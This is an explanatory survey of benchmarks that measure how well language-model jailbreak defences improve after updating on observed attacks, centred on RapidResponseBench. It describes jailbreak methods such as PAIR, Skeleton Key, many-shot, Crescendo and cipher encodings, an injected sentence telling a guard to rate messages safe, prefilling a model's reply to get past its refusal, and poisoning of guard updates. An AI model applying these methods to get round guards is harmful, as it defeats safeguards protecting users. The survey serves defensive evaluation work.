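# Benchmarks for Measuring How Well Defences Hold After Adapting to Observed Attacks

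## What it means to test a defence that learns from attacks

Developers update some language model defences after release. They see a few attacks succeed, use those cases to update the defence, and expect it to block similar attacks. A small group of benchmarks measures whether it does. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, RapidResponseBench.

The attacks are jailbreaks, inputs crafted to make a language model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with writing malware. *Explained*, a newspaper primer by Kumari, traces jailbreaks to a tension in how developers build these models, which have to follow instructions but also refuse some of them. An attacker can exploit this tension by presenting a forbidden request as role-play or spreading it over several innocent-looking messages.

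### A harmless example

Suppose developers have trained a bookshop's assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A customer asks who killed the colonel, and the model refuses. She then says she is rehearsing a stage version and needs the detective's closing speech, and the model writes it, including the murderer's name. This is an example of a jailbreak, in which the spoiler represents the harm.

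The bookshop now adds a guard, a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A tester sends the whole system 100 crafted requests and gets the true ending 40 times. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer despite the defence, is 40%.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic evaluation of guards, counts an attack as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and a judge finds that the model's answer meets the attacker's harmful goal. It also records how often attacks pass the guard alone, and this rate can differ widely from the attack success rate (ASR). Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, let through all 315 of the paper's Bengali-language attacks, but the ASR was only 4.4%, the same as with no guard, because the model seldom gave a harmful answer to those prompts.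 A low ASR is therefore a result of the whole system, and the guard may have contributed nothing to it.

The attack success rate also depends on how answers are judged. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and detail, and counted only a 5 as a success. A more lenient threshold would have raised every attack success rate they report.

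### Why one score stopped being enough

A fixed defence needs only one round of testing. Testers run a set of attacks against it and report the ASR, which stands until the developer releases a new version. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on training attacks and guards against each other, classes most well-known guard models as fixed, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, because their developers trained them on fixed datasets and they do not change after deployment.

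Wang and colleagues tested thirteen fixed guard configurations against nine kinds of attack, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as the target. With no guard, the attack success rate averaged 23.7%. The best configuration, GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before ruling on it, brought the average down to 13.5%. Most of what remained came from one attack, X-Teaming, which works over several turns of conversation and rewrites its prompts as it goes. It succeeded 91% of the time with no guard and 92% of the time against GuardReasoner. Across the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner cut the average from about 15% to under 4%. Eleven of the thirteen configurations let X-Teaming through more than 90% of the time, and the one that did best against it still let it through 64% of the time.

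So a fixed guard can be good against most known attacks but nearly useless against one, and the attacker chooses which attack to use. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews this evaluation and earlier ones, and reports that no defence was best against every attack in any of them.

Guards can also score better on old prompts than on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guards on 1,445 prompts, most from published collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. That gap may be inflated, because Young wrote the new prompts with particular weaknesses in mind and some are very mild. In one example, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access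 to a company's vendor database, and letting this prompt pass is arguably defensible. Young also acknowledges that the study cannot show whether the gap comes from memorised test data or from a difference in prompt style. Still, the drop appears in guards from several companies, and for most of them it exceeds 25 percentage points.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts. F1 falls both when a detector misses attacks and when it flags harmless inputs, and a zero means that it correctly flagged none of the harmful prompts. A drop this large may mean that the detector was designed to catch a different kind of input, so the result is poor evidence about how quickly guards go out of date.

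Results like these came after the change of approach, but the worry behind it was already old. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers had publicly broken even the stronger defences within hours of release. They also note that a decade of computer vision research on classifiers that resist manipulated images had produced little progress. If every static defence eventually breaks, the useful measure is how well a developer can repair one after seeing the break, and from how few examples. Companies had been making such repairs by hand for some time. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security firm, used to collect an attack, label new data and retrain the guard, and handled three or four new threats a month this way.

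### Testing before and after

An adaptive defence is one that its developers, or an automated process they set up, change after deployment in response to attacks it has met. One ASR cannot show whether the change helped. The test needs a sequence:

1. Take the defence as it stands, D0.
2. Show it k observed examples, meaning k attacks that succeeded.
3. Apply an update rule, which turns D0 and the examples into a new defence, Dk.
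4. Run D0 and Dk against the same attacks, none of which the update rule has seen, and record the ASR of each.
5. Send both the same harmless requests and count how many each one refuses.

The improvement is

ASR(D0) − ASR(Dk).

In the bookshop, the developers might show the guard three theatre requests that worked. If the ASR on a fresh batch of attacks then falls from 40% to 10%, the improvement is 30 percentage points. The improvement can't exceed the starting ASR, so two update rules are comparable only if they start from the same D0 and face the same attacks.

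Step 4 uses unseen attacks because a guard could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising the attacks it was shown. A guard that stores the three theatre requests word for word and blocks exact matches scores perfectly on those three but does no better on a fourth. Ming and colleagues avoid this problem by setting aside the 30 or more examples that define each new threat before they draw a test set from real traffic.

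Step 5 is there because a guard that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. Testing on harmless requests can also show improvements that the attack score misses. One of Sangfor's new threats was role-play framing, in which the attacker presents a harmful request as part of a fictional role for the model to play. The original guard already caught 97.4% of these attacks, but it did so by flagging 66.9% of the harmless role-play requests as well. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless requests, so nearly all of the benefit went to ordinary users.

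Running D0 again at step 4 also supplies a control. Without it, a low ASR after the update might only mean that the test attacks were weak. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a guard that retrains itself on inputs it classifies as unusual. Its experiments include versions with the learning switched off, and they track scores on new attacks and on familiar prompts. The defence in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) starts with an empty memory of rules, receives attacks in batches of 20, and is compared with a model that has no defence. After the first batch, the ASR fell to near zero for each of four attack methods. Because the memory started empty, this drop comes from what the update wrote into it, though each stream kept using the same attack method that the rules had come from.

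### What the score belongs to

The test evaluates the update rule together with the data it works on, rather than the final classifier, Dk. Dk is one product of that rule, and the developer will need the rule again when the next attack arrives.

Sangfor's system shows how much a rule can contain. Ming and colleagues write the update as a chain of operations:

new guard = Train(old guard, Filter(Validate(Generate(examples))))

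First, a set of language models uses the examples to write about 4,000 new harmful and harmless samples that follow the same pattern. Automated checks then remove or repair mislabelled samples. The filter runs the old guard on the remaining samples and keeps all those it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus a fraction of the easy ones. Training on the retained samples and those from earlier rounds produces the new guard.

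Changing one step in the update process can change the outcome. For role-play framing, Ming and colleagues kept the observed examples, the generated batch and the type of model the same, and varied only which samples the filter kept. The original guard had an F1 of 84.1 out of 100. Training only on the samples it found hard raised this to 89.4, while their preferred mix of hard and easy samples raised it to 98.4, about the same as training on the full batch of 4,000. If a benchmark reported only "30 examples, F1 of 98.4", readers could attribute to the examples an improvement that came from the generation and filtering. A tester also learns very little about the update rule of an excellent guard if its ASR is 2% both before and after the update.

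### Two meanings of "adaptive"

"Adaptive" also describes attacks that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Suppose the bookshop's guard has learned to block theatre requests, and a customer notices this and asks for the ending as a set of crossword clues. The customer is making an adaptive attack. If the bookshop then collects the crossword requests and uses them to update the guard again, the defence is adaptive.

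A test can include adaptive attacks or an adaptive defence without including both. Wang and colleagues tested fixed guards with adaptive attacks, including X-Teaming. The five steps above allow the reverse, where an adaptive defence is tested on attacks written before the update. A good score then shows that the guard learned from its examples, but not what happens when an attacker studies Dk and looks for a way around it, which is how many published defences have failed.

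Wang and colleagues use "adaptive" in yet another sense. They classify a guard as "dynamic (adaptive)" if it alters the incoming prompt, for instance by swapping random characters to disrupt a carefully tuned attack. Such a guard may never learn anything. From here on, an adaptive defence is always one that changes after deployment because of attacks it has met.

### What the test takes for granted

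In the second step, the defence receives a set of successful attacks, which someone must already have noticed. This is the largest assumption in the scheme. Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that a developer can detect harmful outputs by analysing them after the model has sent them to the user, but not while the model is producing them. They attribute the delay to the fact that careful review may be slow, expensive or reliant on people, and that many services stream the answer to the user word by word. In their benchmark, a language model judges which attacks succeeded before the defence receives the examples.

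A deployed system has to find attack examples in live traffic. Ming and colleagues compared their guard with AdaptiveGuard on six threats. Two of these were kinds of misinformation written as ordinary prose. AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged no samples of either kind, so AdaptiveGuard never updated, and its F1 on one of the two was 18.8. On the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the relevant samples. The test was run by a competitor, and misinformation in plain prose is an unfavourable case for AdaptiveGuard, which was designed to spot strange-looking jailbreaks. Even so, the result shows that a good update rule doesn't help when no examples reach it.

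Sangfor relies on people for this step. Its security staff gather new techniques from customers' reports, internal testing, research papers and online forums, and they confirm each threat before an update begins. Software groups traffic that looks unlike the training data and passes a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. Ming and colleagues keep the human check because an attacker who could feed false examples into the loop could train the guard to make mistakes. They report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff taking over. Both numbers exclude any threats that went unnoticed.

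Noticing an attack is useful only if the harm done by then is tolerable. Peng and colleagues accept that repair after the fact may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do serious damage. Repair suits cases where misuse takes many exchanges with a jailbroken model, or where attackers first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, because the developer then has time to see the attack and respond. A developer cannot tell from ASR(D0) − ASR(Dk) which of these situations applies.

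## How RapidResponseBench works and what it found

RapidResponseBench applies the before-and-after test to five ways of updating a defence, using six attack strategies and three language models. Peng and colleagues from Anthropic, New York University and the MATS research programme published it in November 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so its numbers are useful mainly as a first demonstration of the method.

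For each defence, the benchmark records the ASR on new attacks made the same way as the observed examples (in-distribution) and on altered variants of those attacks (out-of-distribution). It also records the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses. Peng and colleagues repeat all three measurements as the defence sees more examples of each strategy.

### The attacks

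All six strategies work by sending messages to the target model, without access to its internals. Peng and colleagues built them with EasyJailbreak, a toolkit for generating attacks. They also made an altered variant of each strategy, to imitate an attacker who modifies a known attack to get past a changed defence.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
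| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a LaTeX table or Python script that the target has to complete | Hides it in a paragraph that the target has to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the target to attach a warning to harmful material instead of refusing | Also asks the target to open its answer by agreeing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
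| Crescendo | Leads a conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns | Encodes the user's messages in leetspeak or base64 |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes | Encodes it in Morse code |

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, and ASCII codes are numbers that stand for characters.

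Some variants change the original attack more than others. The Cipher variant uses an encoding that the defence has not been exposed to, while the many-shot variant is only longer. The PAIR variant adds misspellings, translations and random characters. The ordinary ReNeLLM attack already uses these techniques, so a defence that has been exposed to a ReNeLLM attack may already have been exposed to them.

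The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a public collection. Peng and colleagues randomly selected 100 requests for each of three sets, with no request in more than one set:

- **Observation set:** the ordinary strategies, run on 100 requests. The defence sees a few of the attacks that succeed.
- **In-distribution test set:** the same strategies, run on 100 different requests.
- **Out-of-distribution test set:** the altered variants, run on another 100.

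Keeping the requests separate matters because a guard can learn the topic of the attacks instead of their method. Suppose every attack the bookshop showed its guard was about the colonel's murder. A guard that blocked all mention of the colonel would do well on more attacks about the colonel, but a customer could still use the theatre trick to get the ending of another novel.

### The target models, the guard and the judge

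The three target models are OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Peng and colleagues chose them as a varied sample of the models a provider might want to defend. They placed Llama-Guard-2-8B, a guard model from Meta, in front of each one to check the user's prompt but not the target's answer. An input guard like this adds little delay and lets the service stream the answer as the model generates it.

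Llama-Guard-2 blocked every ordinary many-shot jailbreak because the prompts contain openly harmful text. The guard is itself a language model and tends to follow instructions, so Peng and colleagues added a fixed sentence to each user message in these attacks, telling the guard to rate the message as safe. This worked, but it meant a defence could learn to block every many-shot attack, including the longer variant, by recognising that sentence. The many-shot results are therefore weak evidence of how well defences would handle an attacker who varies the wording.

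Llama-Guard-2 also has a length limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), so the system cuts the middle out of longer prompts before passing them to the guard. Many-shot prompts are the most likely to exceed the limit, and beyond it, adding more examples may change the guard's input very little.

A language model, Llama-3-Instruct-70B, judges whether each answer is harmful. Peng and colleagues took this judge from JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark for attacks and defences. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), JailbreakBench's developers chose it from six candidates. They tested the candidates on 200 pairs of jailbreak prompts and responses, which three experts labelled with about 95% agreement, and on 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Another candidate, the HarmBench classifier, misclassified many of the harmless examples as successful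 jailbreaks and had a false positive rate of 26.8% over the full set. JailbreakBench bars submitted attacks and defences from using the Llama judge, to prevent people from tuning submissions to it.

Peng and colleagues took the harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of messages people sent to ChatGPT, after automated tools had filtered out inappropriate ones.

### From one example to a thousand attacks

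All five defences rely on proliferation, in which a language model generates training data for the defence by writing many attacks similar to an observed one. Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one observed attack and a different harmful request. The model first summarised the strategy behind the attack and then wrote a new attack that applied the strategy to the new request. Because the model might refuse, Peng and colleagues wrote the opening of its reply and let it continue.

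Peng and colleagues generated about 1,000 attacks per strategy in this way, spread evenly over different harmful requests. One observed example from each of the six strategies therefore produced about 6,000 attacks in total. The total for GPT-4o was about 5,000, because many-shot jailbreaking never succeeded against that model and was left out. The paper does not specify whether the requests used for proliferation overlap with those in the test sets. If they do, the defences had already trained on some of the test topics.

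Some of the generated attacks did not request what they were meant to. One Skeleton Key attack shown in the paper was meant to request instructions for a bomb, but instead requests instructions for a device that warns a community of an emergency. A Cipher attack meant to request ways to break into a network is garbled and ends with a question about how to ensure secure access to it. Even one of the examples that the paper presents as faithful is about self-harm instead of identity theft, its intended topic.

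The paper describes no step that filters out such failures, so they presumably entered the training data labelled as attacks. Sangfor's production system checks for this problem automatically. For RapidResponseBench, the damage may be small, because a failed Skeleton Key attack still has the form of a Skeleton Key attack, and the defence needs to learn that form. But a harmless request labelled as an attack could also teach a guard to block harmless requests, which is one reason to test on WildChat.

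### The five defences

Each defence receives the observed examples, the generated attacks and harmless WildChat messages. The defences differ in what they change and how they handle new prompts.

**Regex** builds a list of regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns for searching text. The bookshop, for example, could write one that matches any message containing "rehearsing" and later "closing speech". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, tries to write one pattern for each observed or generated attack. A script rejects the pattern if it doesn't work as code, fails to match the attack or matches a known harmless prompt. Claude then gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The defence keeps every pattern that passes and blocks any new prompt that matches one of them.

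**Guard Fine-tuning** retrains the guard. Peng and colleagues combined the attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts, about 12,000 prompts in all for most targets, and trained Llama-Guard-2 on them once through. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the guard's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. For a weight matrix W, the adapted guard uses

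W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are the new matrices, r is the small dimension they share and α controls the size of the change. Here r was 8 and α was 32. After training, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold at which the guard blocks a prompt, aiming to keep the system's refusal rate where it had been. The retrained guard then takes the place of the old one.

**Embedding** trains a separate, much simpler classifier. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content should have similar lists. A small public model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts each training prompt into an embedding x, and logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b that separate attacks from harmless prompts:

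P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The classifier uses a new prompt's embedding to compute the probability that the prompt is an attack. Peng and colleagues gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack, which makes the classifier less likely to block a prompt.

**Guard Few-shot** adds example attacks to the guard's input without changing its weights. The defence stores all the attacks with their embeddings. For each new prompt, it retrieves the five stored attacks with the most similar embeddings, and Llama-Guard-2 classifies the prompt with those attacks included as examples. Updating the defence only requires adding attacks to the store.

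**Defense Prompt** works on the target model instead of the guard. For each attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a suffix, a short text added to the end of the prompt, that should make the target refuse the attack but still answer a harmless prompt. Claude is given the target's responses to both and can revise the suffix over five turns. At test time, the defence looks for a stored attack similar to the new prompt and attaches the suffix that worked on it. Unlike the other four defences, Defense Prompt relies on the target model to refuse and blocks nothing itself.

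### Results with one example per strategy

Guard Fine-tuning did best. With one example of each attack strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the in-distribution test and by 93.6% on the out-of-distribution test, averaged across the target models. The paper's abstract gives these reductions as factors of more than 240 and more than 15.

These factors are fold reductions, the ASR before adaptation divided by the ASR after it. The two forms convert into each other:

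fold reduction = ASR(D0) / ASR(Dk)

percentage cut = 100 × (1 − 1 / fold reduction).

When the bookshop's ASR falls from 40% to 10%, that is a 4-fold reduction, or a 75% cut. A 240-fold reduction is a cut of about 99.6%. A 93.6% cut leaves 6.4% of the original ASR, which is a 15.6-fold reduction (1 / 0.064).

The gap between the two tests looks small when the reductions in ASR are given as percentages (99.6% and 93.6%) but large when they are given as factors (240 and 15). About 0.4% of the original ASR remained on the familiar attacks and 6.4% on the altered ones, or 16 times as much. An operator worried about the attacks that still succeed should probably pay more attention to this ratio than to the difference of six percentage points.

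The larger factor also depends on very few successful attacks. If each strategy made one attempt per request, the in-distribution test had 600 attempts for each of two target models and 500 for GPT-4o, or 1,700 in total. Even if all of them had succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave about seven successes, and two more would bring the factor below 200. So "over 240-fold" is best read as meaning that almost no attacks succeeded after the update. A few extra successes would change the out-of-distribution figure less, since it could be based on as many as 109.

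Neither form gives the starting ASR, but a separate experiment on the number of generated attacks allows a rough estimate. In that experiment, Guard Fine-tuning ended with an ASR of about 1.3% across the two test sets combined, again after one example per strategy. The in-distribution ASR can't have been above about 0.4%, so if the two sets carry equal weight, between 2.2% and 2.6% of the altered attacks still succeeded. Dividing by 0.064 gives a starting ASR of between 34% and 41% for these attacks. The estimate would shift somewhat if Peng and colleagues averaged the three models' reductions rather than their success rates.

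### How the ranking changes on altered attacks

Regex was the other strong defence on familiar attacks, reducing the ASR by a factor of more than 15 with one example per strategy. This figure is separate from Guard Fine-tuning's 15-fold reduction on the altered attacks, although the paper uses the same words for both. A developer who ran only the in-distribution test could reasonably have preferred Regex, since anyone can read a pattern, see why it blocked a message and delete it if it causes trouble.

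On the altered variants, Regex lost much more of its effectiveness than Guard Fine-tuning. Embedding also got noticeably worse, while Guard Few-shot held up better than either. All five defences still had a lower ASR than the original system, and their ASR fell further with more examples.

Regex probably declined mostly because of its design. A pattern matches particular characters, and an attack rewritten in Morse code or base64 has few of the characters in the old pattern. Embedding may have a similar weakness, because there is no obvious reason why a small model built to represent ordinary text would place a base64 message near its plain-English equivalent. The two defences that held up best both use Llama-Guard-2, a language model with eight billion parameters that was trained to recognise harmful requests before the update. The paper did not test these explanations directly, for instance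 by fine-tuning a guard without that earlier training.

Defense Prompt sometimes had a lower ASR on the altered attacks than on the familiar ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it generalises well. Some altered attacks may have been less effective to begin with. For example, a target model has to decode a Morse code request before answering it, and small models may do this badly. The percentage cuts for Guard Fine-tuning already account for such differences.

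Every defence raised the refusal rate on harmless WildChat messages, by a margin that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. Guard Fine-tuning raised it least, partly because of its recalibrated threshold and its training on WildChat messages.

All of these results are averages over the target models and attack strategies, so one attack can still work even when the average ASR is low, as X-Teaming did against GuardReasoner. If all six strategies had started with the same ASR, a cut of 93.6% could mean that each kept 6.4% of its original success, or that the update stopped five of them completely while the sixth kept 38%. Peng and colleagues chart the results for each model and strategy separately, but the figures in their text are the averages.

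"One example" means one from each of the six strategies, so the defence saw six attacks in total, and a single retrained guard had to handle all six strategies at once. This is harder in one way than patching against a single new attack, because training on one strategy could interfere with another. It may be easier in another way, because what the guard learns from one encoded attack may help it with the next.

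### Later use of the benchmark

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic adopted this general approach in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, introduced in 2025 for its more capable models, and that OpenAI has proposed something similar.

*Rapid Poison* is also the clearest case of another team reusing the benchmark's materials. Huang and colleagues took the released PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo attacks, 300 of each, and rebuilt the update process with newer models. They replaced Llama-Guard-2 with the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 and used versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 to generate the additional attacks. The GPT and Claude models refused to generate them, which makes the procedure harder to repeat with current models. Huang and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker who can plant text in the observed examples can corrupt the guard trained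 on them.

Huang and colleagues also trained guards on clean examples for comparison, and the results give some evidence that the update process works with a newer guard. A clean guard flagged between 0.8% and 3.2% of the harmless prompts in four collections. In a test that added Harry Potter references to the attacks, it missed none of the PAIR attacks and 6% of the plainly worded harmful requests.

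However, these results do not replicate RapidResponseBench. Huang and colleagues used 900 observed attacks and generated about three new ones from each, whereas Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 from a single example. Huang and colleagues also trained each guard until it classified at least 90% of a validation set correctly for every strategy, so a good score on similar attacks was partly a condition for ending training. They measured only the guards' classifications, not whether a target model gave a harmful answer, so their results include no attack success rate as Peng and colleagues define it.

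Most later adaptive guards have come with their own tests. *AdaptiveGuard* uses a dataset that its developers compiled from ten jailbreak methods. Ming and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter guard through six updates, using three jailbreak techniques and three categories of harmful content that had surfaced while the system was running. *DARWIN* reports that its continually trained guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine existing safety benchmarks. Nobody can rank these systems against Guard Fine-tuning from the published numbers, because the attacks, starting guards and measures all differ.

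Ming and colleagues built a new test because, they argue, the benchmarks people usually run on guards mostly do not grow as new jailbreaks appear. The same objection applies to RapidResponseBench, whose six strategies all date from 2024 or earlier. But because researchers have replaced it with a new test each time, no common measure of progress has emerged since.

No published study appears to have rerun the full benchmark, with both attack tests and the refusal test, on target models from 2025 or 2026. The 99.6% and 93.6% figures therefore still come from one experiment, run by the team that designed the benchmark and all five defences. Peng and colleagues released the attacks, defences and evaluation scripts as open source, so others could repeat the work, but they would probably need to generate new attacks first. Many-shot jailbreaking already failed on GPT-4o, and the benchmark can't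 measure how much an update reduces an attack's success if the attack fails without it.

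## Why familiar and unfamiliar attacks are tested separately

An in-distribution test checks whether an updated defence has learned to block the method behind the attacks it observed. An out-of-distribution test checks whether the defence still works when an attacker changes the method, using attacks that differ from the observed ones in a specified way.

Familiar (in-distribution) and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) attacks both matter because attackers use both. An attacker might copy a published jailbreak and fill in a new request, which produces an in-distribution attack, or edit the jailbreak after finding that the copy no longer works, which produces an out-of-distribution one.

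### A filter that memorises a phrase

Suppose one of the bookshop's customers posts the theatre trick online as a template, and it spreads among the others. Everyone who uses it changes the title of the novel but keeps the line "we open on Friday". The bookshop collects three of these requests, and its new filter blocks any message containing that line.

A tester writes 100 requests from the same template, about novels that the three observed requests never mentioned. Before the update, 40 of them obtained the ending, but now none do, so the in-distribution ASR is zero. The tester then writes 100 requests in which a customer claims to be recording a radio play and doesn't mention Friday. Before the update, 40 of these worked, and 40 still do.

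The filter has learned to recognise a phrase, not the theatre trick. The in-distribution test cannot show this, because every attack in that test contains the phrase.

Averaging the two results would hide the problem. Compare the phrase filter with a guard that has learned, imperfectly, to recognise people asking for a novel's last scene:

| | Template, new novels | Radio play | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
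| Before the update | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Phrase filter | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Imperfect guard | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The averages are equal only because the tester used the same number of each kind of attack. If 80% of the test attacks came from the template, the phrase filter would have an ASR of 8% and the guard 20%. If only 20% did, the phrase filter would have an ASR of 32% and the guard would still have 20%. The tester's choice of mix would therefore largely determine which defence looks better.

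Separate scores also help a developer decide what to fix. If the in-distribution ASR stays high, the defence failed to learn from the examples in the update, perhaps because the training was too short or the generated attacks were faulty. If only the out-of-distribution ASR stays high, the defence learned too narrowly, and more varied training attacks might help. The Regex defence in RapidResponseBench, a real counterpart to the phrase filter, did well on familiar attacks and clearly worse on altered ones.

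An update can also make a detector worse at attacks that the update did not cover. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal activity. One of them compares each new prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They replaced some of the harmful reference prompts with prompts shaped like one particular attack and then reset the detector's threshold, which is close to updating a defence on observed examples. They found that better coverage of one family of attacks can reduce coverage of others, and the gain and the loss would partly cancel in an average. Because the bank stayed the same size, every new reference prompt displaced an old one, so a guard that keeps its old training data might lose less coverage.

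### What a tester can hold out

Holding something out means keeping it out of the update and using it only in the test. Testers can draw different conclusions from a good score depending on how much they held out. The levels below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Held out | In the bookshop | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful request | The same template, about other novels | The defence blocks this method on new topics, possibly by spotting a fixed phrase |
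| The variant | A radio play instead of a stage play | The defence also withstands this particular edit |
| The whole strategy | Crossword clues, when the shop has seen only theatre requests | The defence has learned something that different methods share |
| The data source | Attacks that another bookshop collected | The result does not depend on how one team wrote or gathered its attacks |
| The later period | Attacks that customers first tried after the update | The defence coped with what attackers did next, during that period |

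Even the easiest level can give misleading results if the test prompts have more in common than the attack. Tehabsim and colleagues examined a published set of attacks called SAA, which add a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. The prompts varied mainly in those strings and all shared one underlying request, so a detector could have scored perfectly by recognising that request. They therefore built a new set with 850 different requests, each in an SAA template with one of the original strings. They also ran the same requests without the strings, because a detector that flags the bare requests just as often is reacting to the topic rather than the attack. They did not adjust the strings to suit the new requests, so some of the rebuilt prompts may no longer work as jailbreaks, but the set can still show whether a detector recognises the form of the attack.

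In RapidResponseBench, every altered attack that Peng and colleagues held out was a variant of a strategy the defence had already seen. The 93.6% cut in attack success rate (ASR) is therefore evidence about modified attacks, and it does not show how the same defence would handle a completely new strategy.

Because both tests use new requests, a difference between the two percentage reductions should come mainly from the change to the attack rather than from the requests.

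The same attacks could support a harder test. A tester could show the defence five of the six strategies, measure the ASR on the sixth, and repeat this until each strategy has been left out once. Peng and colleagues did not report such a test. It would need six updates instead of one, and it might still be too easy because some of the strategies are similar. In both PAIR and Crescendo, for instance, a second language model writes the attack.

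One difficulty in holding out strategies is deciding when two attacks count as different. Wang and colleagues sort jailbreaks into five categories: manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. Their generation-based attacks include TAP, which, like PAIR, uses an attacking model to refine its prompts. If a tester trains a guard on PAIR and holds out TAP, the training data still contains a close relative of the held-out attack. Holding out the whole generation-based category would be a harder test and support a stronger claim.

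Using dates avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which attacks count as new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that detectors tend to get worse as new attacks appear.

### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives evidence on how much the choice of level can matter. It collects 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or other material that a model processes.

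Fomin's main classifier is simple. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads a prompt, and the program records the numbers in the model's final layer at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression then turns these numbers into a score for how likely the prompt is to be malicious. Fomin tested the classifier in three ways:

- **Cross-validation** divides the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and rotates.
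- **Held-out test sets** use the official test prompts that six of the datasets provide. The classifier has trained on other prompts from the same datasets.
- **Leave-one-dataset-out** trains on every dataset except one, tests on the missing one and rotates. Fomin merged two datasets that share the same hidden password and instructions, which left 17 rounds.

The measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged, as the threshold for flagging moves. It has a simpler reading:

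AUC = P(a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one).

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Held-out test sets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

The classifier put the wrong prompt first in 8.8% of pairs, about 22 times the 0.4% rate in cross-validation, though its AUC of 0.912 may still sound good. AUC also doesn't measure performance at the single threshold an operator has to choose. Tehabsim and colleagues found cases in which a detector with a high AUC caught few attacks from a particular family at a threshold strict enough to spare harmless users.

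The AUC also fell for the other models Fomin tested, from 0.999 to 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B and from 0.998 to 0.829 with the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B. It was also hard to predict how well a classifier would do on unfamiliar attacks. The Llama-based and Qwen-3.5-2B classifiers both had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, but when Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of prompt injections aimed at models that use tools, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B classifier caught none.

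One likely reason for the gap is that datasets have recognisable styles. A second classifier, using the same internal numbers, correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the prompts are either all malicious or all harmless, so recognising the dataset is enough to label the prompt. A classifier can learn to label anything resembling an email from Enron, the defunct energy company, as harmless. The phrase filter has the same flaw on a smaller scale.

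Fomin's attempts to confirm this explanation had mixed results. In a version of the classifier built on more interpretable features, removing the 14 features that seemed most tied to particular datasets barely changed the AUC, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Single-label datasets don't fully explain it either, since a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained across five datasets that contain a substantial share of both malicious and harmless prompts. Seven standard remedies, such as giving each dataset equal weight, did little to help.

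Some of the fall in AUC could also come from how Fomin calculated the leave-one-dataset-out figure, which pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. A score of 0.3 from one classifier may mean the same as 0.6 from another, and the best threshold varied widely between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. But pooling can't explain the whole fall, because the classifier also ranked prompts badly within some datasets. Its AUC was only 0.655 on BIPIA, another collection of prompt injections.

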